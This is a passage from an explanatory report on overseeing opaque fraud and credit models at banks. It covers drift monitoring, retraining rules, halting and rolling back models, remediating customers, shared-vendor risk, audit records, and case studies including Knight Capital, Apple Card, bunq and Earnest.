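| Medium risk | 8% | 10% | 0.02 × ln(0.10 ÷ 0.08) = 0.0045 |
| High risk | 2% | 5% | 0.03 × ln(0.05 ÷ 0.02) = 0.0275 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | About 0.035 |

Many firms start to investigate when the index reaches 0.1, and Solozobov gives 0.2 as the usual sign of a significant shift. He adds that such thresholds have no theoretical basis. Here the index is 0.035, below both thresholds, although the high-risk band has grown to two and a half times its original size. If the medium band had stayed at 8%, the high-risk band would have had to more than quadruple for the index to reach 0.1.

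The problem gets worse when the important band is smaller. If a bank normally refuses 0.5% of payments and suddenly refuses 1.5%, an index based on two bands, refused and approved, is only about 0.011. At a million payments a day, the rise adds 10,000 refusals a day. The bank should therefore set a separate alarm for the share of payments above the threshold.

A bank should set its alarms by the size of the harm rather than by statistical significance, because with a million payments almost any change is significant. A rise in the high-risk band from 2% to 2.05% is more than three times what chance would normally produce, but it involves only 500 payments. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a study of supply-chain models in which every test found a highly significant change, but none of the changes mattered in practice.

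### Whether to retrain

Retraining a model in response to drift can make things worse. For example, if a broken feed marks every device as new, retraining teaches the model that new devices are normal.

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues tested a more cautious set of rules in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026). Their software retrains a model only if it detects a change, has enough outcomes to learn from and can measure a fall in performance. Otherwise, it can alert a person and keep the old model running. A retrained model has to pass two trial stages, and the software restores the old version if the new one fails. If corrupted data caused the failure, the software blocks retraining until the data recover or a time limit passes.

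The rules didn't do better than simpler policies overall. On 13 streams of data, none from a bank's live system, no policy ranked significantly above or below them. When one retraining counted as much as one wrong prediction, removing the trial stages improved the results on 11 streams. On the stream designed to test corrupted data, the cautious rules did worse than policies that simply retrained.

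These results are a weak argument against trials at a bank. Validating a new fraud model costs far more than one wrong decision, and the rules beat three simple policies at once when retraining costs were higher. That result held on only four streams and within a limited range of costs. The study also gave every error the same cost, whereas a bad release at a bank can cause thousands of customers to be refused in an hour. The trial stages are a kind of insurance against such failures, so they can be worthwhile even if they usually lose money in an average year.

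### When a shared base model changes

A bank should count anything that could alter the decision on an identical payment as a change. This includes new weights, a new threshold, different bands for payment amounts, a redefined input and a vendor's data update.

Comparing totals isn't enough to judge a change to a model. Suppose the old and new versions each refuse 5,000 of the same million payments, but only 4,000 of those payments are refused by both. The stability index could be zero even though the new version refuses 1,000 payments that the old one approved. Somebody should look at a sample of those 1,000 before the launch.

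Transaction foundation models make this harder, because fraud scoring, credit and money-laundering alerts may all depend on one base model. When developers retrain it, the numbers in its embeddings can change meaning. In an earlier example, an embedding held the numbers 2 and 1, and weights of 0.3 and −0.1 gave a score of 0.5. If the retrained network puts the same information in the opposite order, the old weights give

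0.3 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.1

The new base model may be better than the old one, but the fraud score is now wrong. Revolut's small task corrections have a similar weakness, because each was trained to fit a particular version of the large network.

Retraining the base model therefore changes every use that depends on it, even if nobody has touched the code for that use. The bank needs a list of these uses, with an owner for each. It can keep the old base running and move each use to the new one after that use passes its own tests. A model that picks offers for the app may need an afternoon of checks, while a credit model may need months. Moving the uses at different times also reduces the aggregate risk that US guidance asks banks to consider, because a flaw is less likely to affect fraud scoring and money-laundering alerts on the same day. The bank should set a final date for the move, or it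 will end up maintaining several old base models.

The vendor of a purchased model decides when to retrain it. Lewis Silkin reports that firms increasingly negotiate over model updates in their AI contracts. A bank should ask for advance notice, the right to delay an update, and a version number with every score. It can also repeat the test with identical payments every night, in case the vendor changes something without notice.

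### Stopping before anyone has found the fault

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order router. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had copied new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders switched it on. That code kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customers' requests. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

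The router was ordinary software, not a neural network. Knight's engineers could read every line of it and still didn't find the fault in time, so a bank should plan to stop an opaque model without first understanding what went wrong.

Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts. Knight also had no procedure for halting the router. A bank should agree in advance when to stop a model and who may stop it, including outside working hours. For example, it might stop a model if refusals run at three times their normal rate for ten minutes.

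Some limits should work automatically. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion and, if they grew at a steady rate, passed $2 million in about a second.

A bank could cap the number of payments its model may refuse in an hour and the total value it may approve without a second check. For example, a bank that processes a million payments a day and normally refuses 0.5% of them refuses about 200 an hour. If the model suddenly refused everything, it would reach a cap of 600 in under a minute, and the software could then switch to a fallback.

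The fallback might be a scorecard or a short list of rules. It will catch less fraud than the main model, but the bank needs it because it can't safely approve or refuse every payment while engineers look for the fault. The fallback should make real decisions on a small share of payments every day, so that staff know it works and update it when fraud changes. Leaving unused software in place is dangerous. At Knight, a change in 2005 had broken the old code's ability to stop, and nobody had retested it. The fallback shouldn't depend on the same embeddings, data feed or vendor as the main model.

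Another option is to restore the previous version, along with everything it needs to run. Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and incoming orders then switched on the old code there too, which made the problem worse. A bank could make a similar mistake if it restored last month's fraud formula but kept this month's embeddings. The bank should store the weights, inputs, threshold and rules together and practise restoring them.

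### Repairing the harm

Stopping a model doesn't help the customers it has already harmed. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against Bank of America describes an automated fraud filter for prepaid cards that carried unemployment benefits. When customers reported payments they hadn't made, the filter checked three indicators. If any matched, the bank rejected the claim and usually froze the account. From September 2020 to June 2021, the bank wrongly rejected about 188,000 claims this way without investigating further.

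The filter's three indicators are easy to read, so opacity didn't cause this failure. According to the CFPB, Bank of America knew or should have known that the filter would make mistakes. An internal presentation described individual account reviews as "unmanageable" because there were so many accounts. The bank agreed to the order without admitting or denying most of the findings.

The case also shows how complaints can fail as a warning, because a count of completed complaints would have missed many of the people in trouble. In late 2020, callers waited more than an hour on average to report a problem. To unlock their accounts, customers in California generally had to verify their identity with a state agency that had resolved only 1% of its calls in August 2020.

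The CFPB ordered the bank to find the affected customers, including those who no longer had accounts, and repay the claims it had wrongly rejected. The bank also had to pay a lump sum for the harm caused by the freeze and let customers claim more if they could prove larger losses. An independent company would review those further claims. The bank also had to pay a $100 million penalty.

A bank that uses an opaque model needs to be ready to find the people affected by a fault. If it records which version of the model made each decision, it can rescore the payments from the faulty period with a corrected model and contact the people whose results change. If it waited for complaints, it would miss anyone who gave up without complaining.

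JD Supra's *CFPB Orders National Bank to Pay Nearly $21 Million For Alleged Misconduct* describes similar allegations against another bank, based in Minneapolis, that widened its criteria for freezing accounts in the summer of 2020 and froze tens of thousands. This bank also neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Widening the criteria changes the model, and a trial on a few hundred accounts might have exposed the problem.

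### When many firms make the same mistake

Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 1% of honest applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, almost no honest applicant will be refused by all ten. If they use the same model and data, they all refuse the same 1,000 of every 100,000 honest applicants. Each lender's error rate is 1% in both cases, so a lender can't tell which is happening by monitoring only its own decisions. Similarly, a thief who gets past a model at one bank can use the same method at every other bank that uses it.

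The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) sets out the concerns of its Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the whole financial system. If many firms rely on the same open-source components or data, one hidden error could lead them all to misprice credit, and the resulting losses could make them cut lending together. Trading models built on the same data could sell the same assets at once, and the failure of a widely used vendor could stop urgent payments at many firms. In November 2026 the committee also warned about AI agents at different firms reacting to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

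These scenarios are hypothetical. The Bank compares the first to the 2008 financial crisis, when many lenders misjudged the same risk. The crisis shows how much damage a shared mistake can do, but not that AI makes one more likely. The Bank also accepts that AI could improve risk management and more personalised investments might make markets less uniform. The trading simulations by Dou and colleagues show that identical algorithms can harm a market together, but they don't measure how often banks' fraud or credit models fail on the same cases.

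There is better evidence that one provider's failure can spread. heise online's *Paypal* reports that German banks stopped many PayPal direct debits in August 2025 after PayPal's fraud screening apparently failed. A German newspaper put the total at more than €10 billion, though a banking source gave Reuters a lower range, according to Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*. PayPal said only that a temporary interruption had affected certain transactions. The banks could all be affected without sharing a model because they received payments from the same company.

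Firms depend on a few suppliers. Lewis Silkin reports that in the 2026 UK survey, the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of reported provider relationships, and the three largest suppliers of AI models accessed online accounted for 54%. Only a minority of firms had tested a plan for leaving a provider. But these figures cover all uses of AI and count relationships, not payments, so they don't show how many banks share a fraud model.

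Supervisors don't have much better data. The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2025), which advises the G20 on financial risks, suggests indicators of how critical, concentrated and replaceable AI suppliers are. It also said that limited data and a lack of transparency make dependence on suppliers and correlations between markets especially hard to monitor, according to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). Crisanto and colleagues found in 2024 that most authorities still relied on each firm to manage its own suppliers, an approach in which nobody monitors the combined risk.

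British law lets regulators oversee critical suppliers directly, but they had not yet used these powers in April 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The government expected to make its first decisions that year on which suppliers to include. The Bank of England has been simulating AI risks, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). Legal 500 reports that the FCA also plans to extend its incident-reporting rules to serious AI failures and near misses. Firms' reports could reveal that several of them had the same fault.

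A supervisor could measure shared errors more directly by giving two banks the same test payments. If each bank's model misses 10% of the frauds and the models' errors are unrelated, about 1% of the frauds will get past both. If 8% get past both, the models share most of their errors. Some frauds are hard for any model to catch, so the supervisor would also need to test pairs of banks that use different vendors and data, for comparison. Neither bank could do this alone, because it would need the other's results.

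## Who answers for a wrong decision

When a bank's model wrongly refuses a payment, the bank has to answer to the customer. Responsibility within the bank depends on what each person could have known and what they did about it.

Suppose a bank buys a pretrained network from a vendor, and the bank's own developer adapts it to score card purchases for fraud. After the vendor updates the network in March, purchases from small jewellers get higher fraud scores, and the bank wrongly refuses 3,000 of them over two weeks.

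| | What they could have known | What they would have struggled to know |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | That it had changed the network, and how scores moved on its own test payments | Where the bank had set its threshold |
| Developer | Which payments the old and new versions treated differently | Whether the newly refused payments were honest |
| Business owner, such as the head of card payments | That refusals and complaints were rising | Why the scores had risen |
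| Validator | That the approved tests covered only the old version | That the network had changed, if nobody told them |
| Senior manager | Whether anyone had to approve vendor updates | Whether a week of extra refusals meant a fault or a fraud attack |
| Board | That a critical system depended on a vendor the bank couldn't inspect | Anything about jewellers |
| Supervisor | Whether the bank had a procedure for vendor updates | That the refusals were wrong, until customers complained |

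Nobody in the table could have explained why the network scored the ring 0.91. But most of them could have learned something that would have prevented the refusals or ended them sooner, so the network's opacity is a poor excuse. The business owner probably has the weakest defence, because they chose the threshold and could see the refusals rising every day.

### The decision record

An auditor who looks into the ring purchase in September needs to know what the bank's systems did in March.

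| Record | Example | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Vendor network 7.2, fraud layers 3.1 | The current version may give a different score |
| Inputs as they stood | £2,400, a new shop, a device first seen two days earlier, the stored embeddings | Today's data include things that happened after the payment |
| Score | 0.91 | It shows what the bank acted on |
| Threshold | 0.90, approved by the card risk committee on 12 January | It shows who chose the cut-off, and when |
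| Rules applied | No hand-written rule matched | A rule may have refused the payment whatever the score |
| Human action | None before the refusal; a call-centre worker unblocked the card at 16:40 | It shows whether anyone reviewed the decision |
| Notice sent | An app message at 15:02, with its exact wording | It shows whether the bank told the customer the truth |

The bank should save the original score even if it can calculate it again. Different chips may add up the same numbers in a different order, which can change the last decimal places. A payment that scored just above the threshold in March could then fall just below it when the bank recalculates the score in September.

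#### Reproducing a score and justifying it

If the auditor reruns the model and gets 0.91 again, the record is probably complete, but the bank may still have been wrong to refuse the payment. For example, if a broken data feed had marked every device as new, the rerun would use the same false input and produce the same score.

To justify the refusal, the bank has to show that the inputs were correct, that somebody had validated this version of the model for this use, and that it had a good reason for setting the threshold at 0.90. It should also show that it treated similar customers alike. The auditor could find the 200 payments most like the ring purchase and check how many the bank refused and how many of the approved ones turned out to be fraudulent. If almost none of the approved payments were fraudulent, the refusal is hard to justify, even though the bank can reproduce it exactly.

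#### What internal audit checks

Internal auditors might check that people followed the bank's rules for models by drawing a random sample of decisions, rebuilding each one from its record, and confirming that the bank had approved the model version and threshold in use that day. If all 59 records in a random sample are complete, the auditors can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all records are incomplete.

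They should also look for controls that are written down but not followed. The student lender Earnest had a policy requiring its compliance officer to receive written certification that each new lending criterion met the company's fair-lending rules. The officer never received any, according to the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the company's settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. An auditor could have discovered this by asking to see the certificates, without knowing anything about the models.

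### Apple Card

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He blamed a "black box" algorithm, and customer service couldn't explain the difference. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar experience. Within days, Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, raised both wives' limits to match their husbands'.

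The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes the inquiry that followed. The department had much better evidence than the couples did. It reviewed several thousand pages of records and interviewed applicants who had complained. It also ran a regression on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants to estimate whether women still got worse results than men after accounting for differences in credit history, income and other factors. The department found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results, and found no unlawful discrimination.

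The department also asked the bank to explain its decision on each person who had complained to the department. Each time, the bank named factors such as credit score, debt and missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit records, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

The regression is stronger evidence than these explanations, because the department doesn't describe how the bank identified the factors. But the regression can't show whether the credit characteristics themselves are fair. The department acknowledged that credit scores can reflect past discrimination even when a lender uses them lawfully.

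Goldman Sachs could explain its decisions to a regulator but not to its customers, and it faced an inquiry that lasted about 16 months. The regulator criticised the bank's customer service, its lack of transparency and a rule that made customers wait six months before appealing against their credit terms. US law required the bank to give reasons only when it refused credit, not when it offered a low limit. A short explanation of the limits might have spared the bank most of the trouble.

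### bunq and the Dutch central bank

The online bank bunq gave each new customer a standard profile based on data analysis and AI, and watched for activity that didn't fit it. A regular user might be aged 18 to 60, make up to 150 payments a month and hold no more than €10,000. De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, objected that bunq was assigning profiles instead of finding out why each customer wanted an account. In 2019 it ordered bunq to change its methods.

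In October 2022, the country's highest economic administrative court ruled that the law requires a bank to establish the purpose of an account but doesn't prescribe how, according to Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence*. This meant bunq could infer the purpose from its profiles and monitor payments against them. The court also criticised DNB's evidence. Silicon Canals' *Amsterdam's bunq wins AML appeal against DNB* quotes the court's finding that DNB hadn't made clear why bunq should ask existing business customers more questions.

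bunq (2022) called the ruling a "historic" victory, but it was a partial one. In DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022), the central bank pointed out that the court had upheld its findings on three other duties: checking where customers' money came from, identifying the real owners of business customers, and applying stricter checks to politicians and other prominent people.

Opacity played little part in the ruling because the court could assess a profile with an age range and a payment limit without examining the analysis behind it. The ruling gives other banks room to use data-driven checks, but it doesn't show how a Dutch court would treat a network that flags customers for reasons nobody can state.

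Poor records later counted against bunq. DNB fined the bank €2.6 million after examining how it had monitored high-risk customers from January 2021 to May 2022. DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025) describes alerts that staff hadn't investigated properly or at all. bunq also couldn't show why it had reported some transactions to the authorities but not similar ones. The full decision, *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete aan bunq B.V* (2025), recounts that DNB told bunq its files lacked the reasons for alerts and for how staff had resolved them.

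bunq objected, arguing among other things that faults in record-keeping don't by themselves break the law. DNB rejected the objection in October 2025, and bunq appealed the following month. Its argument is reasonable in principle, because a bank may investigate an alert well and write it up badly. But without a record, nobody outside the bank can tell a badly recorded investigation from one that never happened.

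Two Dutch fines from 2026 also concern what staff did after a warning. DNB fined the payment company CCV €2.65 million because its monitoring system hadn't worked properly for a long time and staff hadn't sufficiently investigated its alerts (DNB, 2026). The Dutch conduct regulator, AFM, fined bunq €170,000 for responding late to complaints from victims of online fraud (*Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete*, 2026).

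### Earnest

Earnest agreed in July 2025 to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million and change how it lends. It denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for unequal effects on different groups. One model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college or university. The state said this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until 2023, a separate rule automatically refused applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card.

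Neither the rule nor that model was opaque. The model was a scorecard with hand-chosen inputs and weights, so anyone at Earnest could have seen that it counted the default rate. Such problems are easier to find in a readable model, but only if someone checks it.

Opacity caused problems with the notices sent to refused applicants. Staff at the lender Earnest picked reasons from a drop-down menu that at various times omitted some of the factors the lending models used. If the real reason was missing, they chose another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the lending model had refused the application, "without insight as to why the model declined" it.

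The settlement requires Earnest to have ways to ensure that it uses interpretable models for lending and to validate each reason on every notice. For each application, Earnest must store the inputs, the prediction, how it used the prediction, the decision, any price it offered and how the loan turned out. It must also document automated lending decisions and keep the documents for four years. The settlement binds only Earnest, but other lenders could use it as a checklist.

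The state might find part of this case harder to bring now, because that part relied on the federal ban on unintentional discrimination in lending, which the CFPB stopped recognising in July 2026. But the state also claimed that Earnest had broken Massachusetts consumer law.

### What a vendor contract can and can't do

Goldman Sachs and Apple advertised their card as "created by Apple, not a bank", but the New York inquiry treated Goldman Sachs as responsible for lending decisions because it set the credit policy and approved applicants. Much the same applies when a lender or bank buys a model. The lender must still give refused applicants reasons, and the bank must still monitor customers for money laundering. A vendor can help with this work, but a private contract can't change whom the law holds responsible. The vendor may have its own duties, as SCHUFA did under EU data protection law,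 in addition to the bank's.

The contract with the vendor determines whether the bank can oversee the model and who pays when something goes wrong. An audit right lets the bank inspect documents, test the model and see the vendor's own test results. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires contracts for technology that supports critical functions to give both the firm and its supervisor rights of access, inspection and audit. Because access to an opaque model's weights is of little use, the bank would do better to make the vendor keep each old version, and the data it used, for as long as customers can dispute decisions made with it.

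The contract should also require the vendor to give notice of anything that affects scores, including data updates it regards as routine. In the March example, with 30 days' warning, the bank could have found the problem with jewellers before it refused anyone.

Liability clauses usually protect the vendor. The American Banker article on model risk reports that vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees. If the bank pays £400,000 a year and the 3,000 wrong refusals cost it £900,000 in compensation and repairs, it can recover at most £400,000 from the vendor. Insurance may not cover the other £500,000, because since 1 January 2026 US insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. That exclusion could apply to a pretrained fraud scorer if the bank's insurer considers the model generative.

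### Senior managers in the United Kingdom

A fine paid by a bank costs its shareholders money but may not affect the person who made the mistake. Since 2016, the UK's senior managers regime has required each senior manager at a bank to have a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in an area the manager is responsible for, regulators can fine or ban the manager if they show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The PRA also expects each bank to make a senior manager responsible for its overall approach to model risk.

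A senior manager can take reasonable steps without following a network's calculations. They could insist on independent validation before launch, limits on what the model may do, alerts when refusals rise sharply, and a named person who can switch it off. They should keep a record of their questions and the answers. Accepting a vendor's assurances without checking them is risky. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over a failed computer migration. It found that he hadn't made sure the bank got enough assurance that its main supplier was ready.

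It is less clear how much assurance a manager needs for an opaque model. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to address this by the end of the year in practical guidance on managers' accountability for harm caused by AI and on how consumer protection rules apply to AI. The committee also recommended stress tests for AI-related shocks and direct oversight of major AI and cloud suppliers. Without guidance, managers might reject useful models out of caution, or could excuse carelessness by saying that "reasonable" was never defined.

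The United States has no direct equivalent to the regime. American Banker proposes testing whether a bank could, if a regulator asked, name the person accountable for each AI agent in a critical process without making a phone call. This test would suit either country.

### The dispute over US examiners' powers

US agencies have recently limited what their examiners may criticise. Reuters' *US regulators cancel bank exams as Trump rollback gathers pace* (2025) reported that the agencies had postponed, narrowed or cancelled some examinations and were issuing fewer "matters requiring attention", the formal letters they use to tell a bank to fix a problem. Most of the changes concerned issues such as climate and reputational risk, but the agencies also narrowed some examinations of critical banking issues.

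The agencies want supervision to focus on the financial risks that can make a bank fail. The OCC added that its approach should let banks support economic growth. Banks had long complained that the letters were too numerous and too harsh. Layoffs and a hiring freeze were also factors in some cases. Critics replied that weak supervision had contributed to the collapse of three lenders in 2023.

In 2026, the agencies adopted stricter tests for when their staff can act against a bank. A Federal Reserve policy from September, quoted in FedScoop's *Financial agency rule changes leave banks open to cyber threats, Elizabeth Warren*, now lets staff take enforcement action over an unsafe practice only if they believe it creates "an abnormal probability of abnormal harm" to the bank's financial condition. Warren wrote that a separate OCC and FDIC rule lets examiners act on a cybersecurity weakness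 only if material financial harm is likely, not just possible or plausible.

Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked all three agencies on 23 October 2026 to withdraw the changes. She argued that examiners can't easily determine whether a cyber risk is "abnormal", especially while AI is changing so quickly, and that the changes would give banks less reason to maintain strict controls. The Federal Reserve confirmed receiving her letter but didn't comment further.

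Her letters concern cyberattacks, but the same objection applies to opaque models. Wrongly refusing 3,000 purchases would barely affect a large bank's finances, however badly it affected the customers. SR 26-2 isn't binding and depends partly on the threat of action over unsafe practices, so a narrower definition of "unsafe" weakens it too. Examiners can still cite a bank for breaking a law, such as the one requiring accurate reasons for refusing a loan, but blocking a card payment often breaks no law.

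The agencies reasonably argue that a bank with 40 minor findings to fix may neglect the one that could ruin it. Their test works less well when nobody knows how a model will behave. If a bank has never tested its fraud model on new customers, an examiner can show that harm is possible but would need that test to show that it is likely.

The FDIC has since asked how its technology examinations should distinguish unsafe adoption from controlled experiments, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. The agency could start by letting examiners require a missing test or decision record without first proving that harm is likely.
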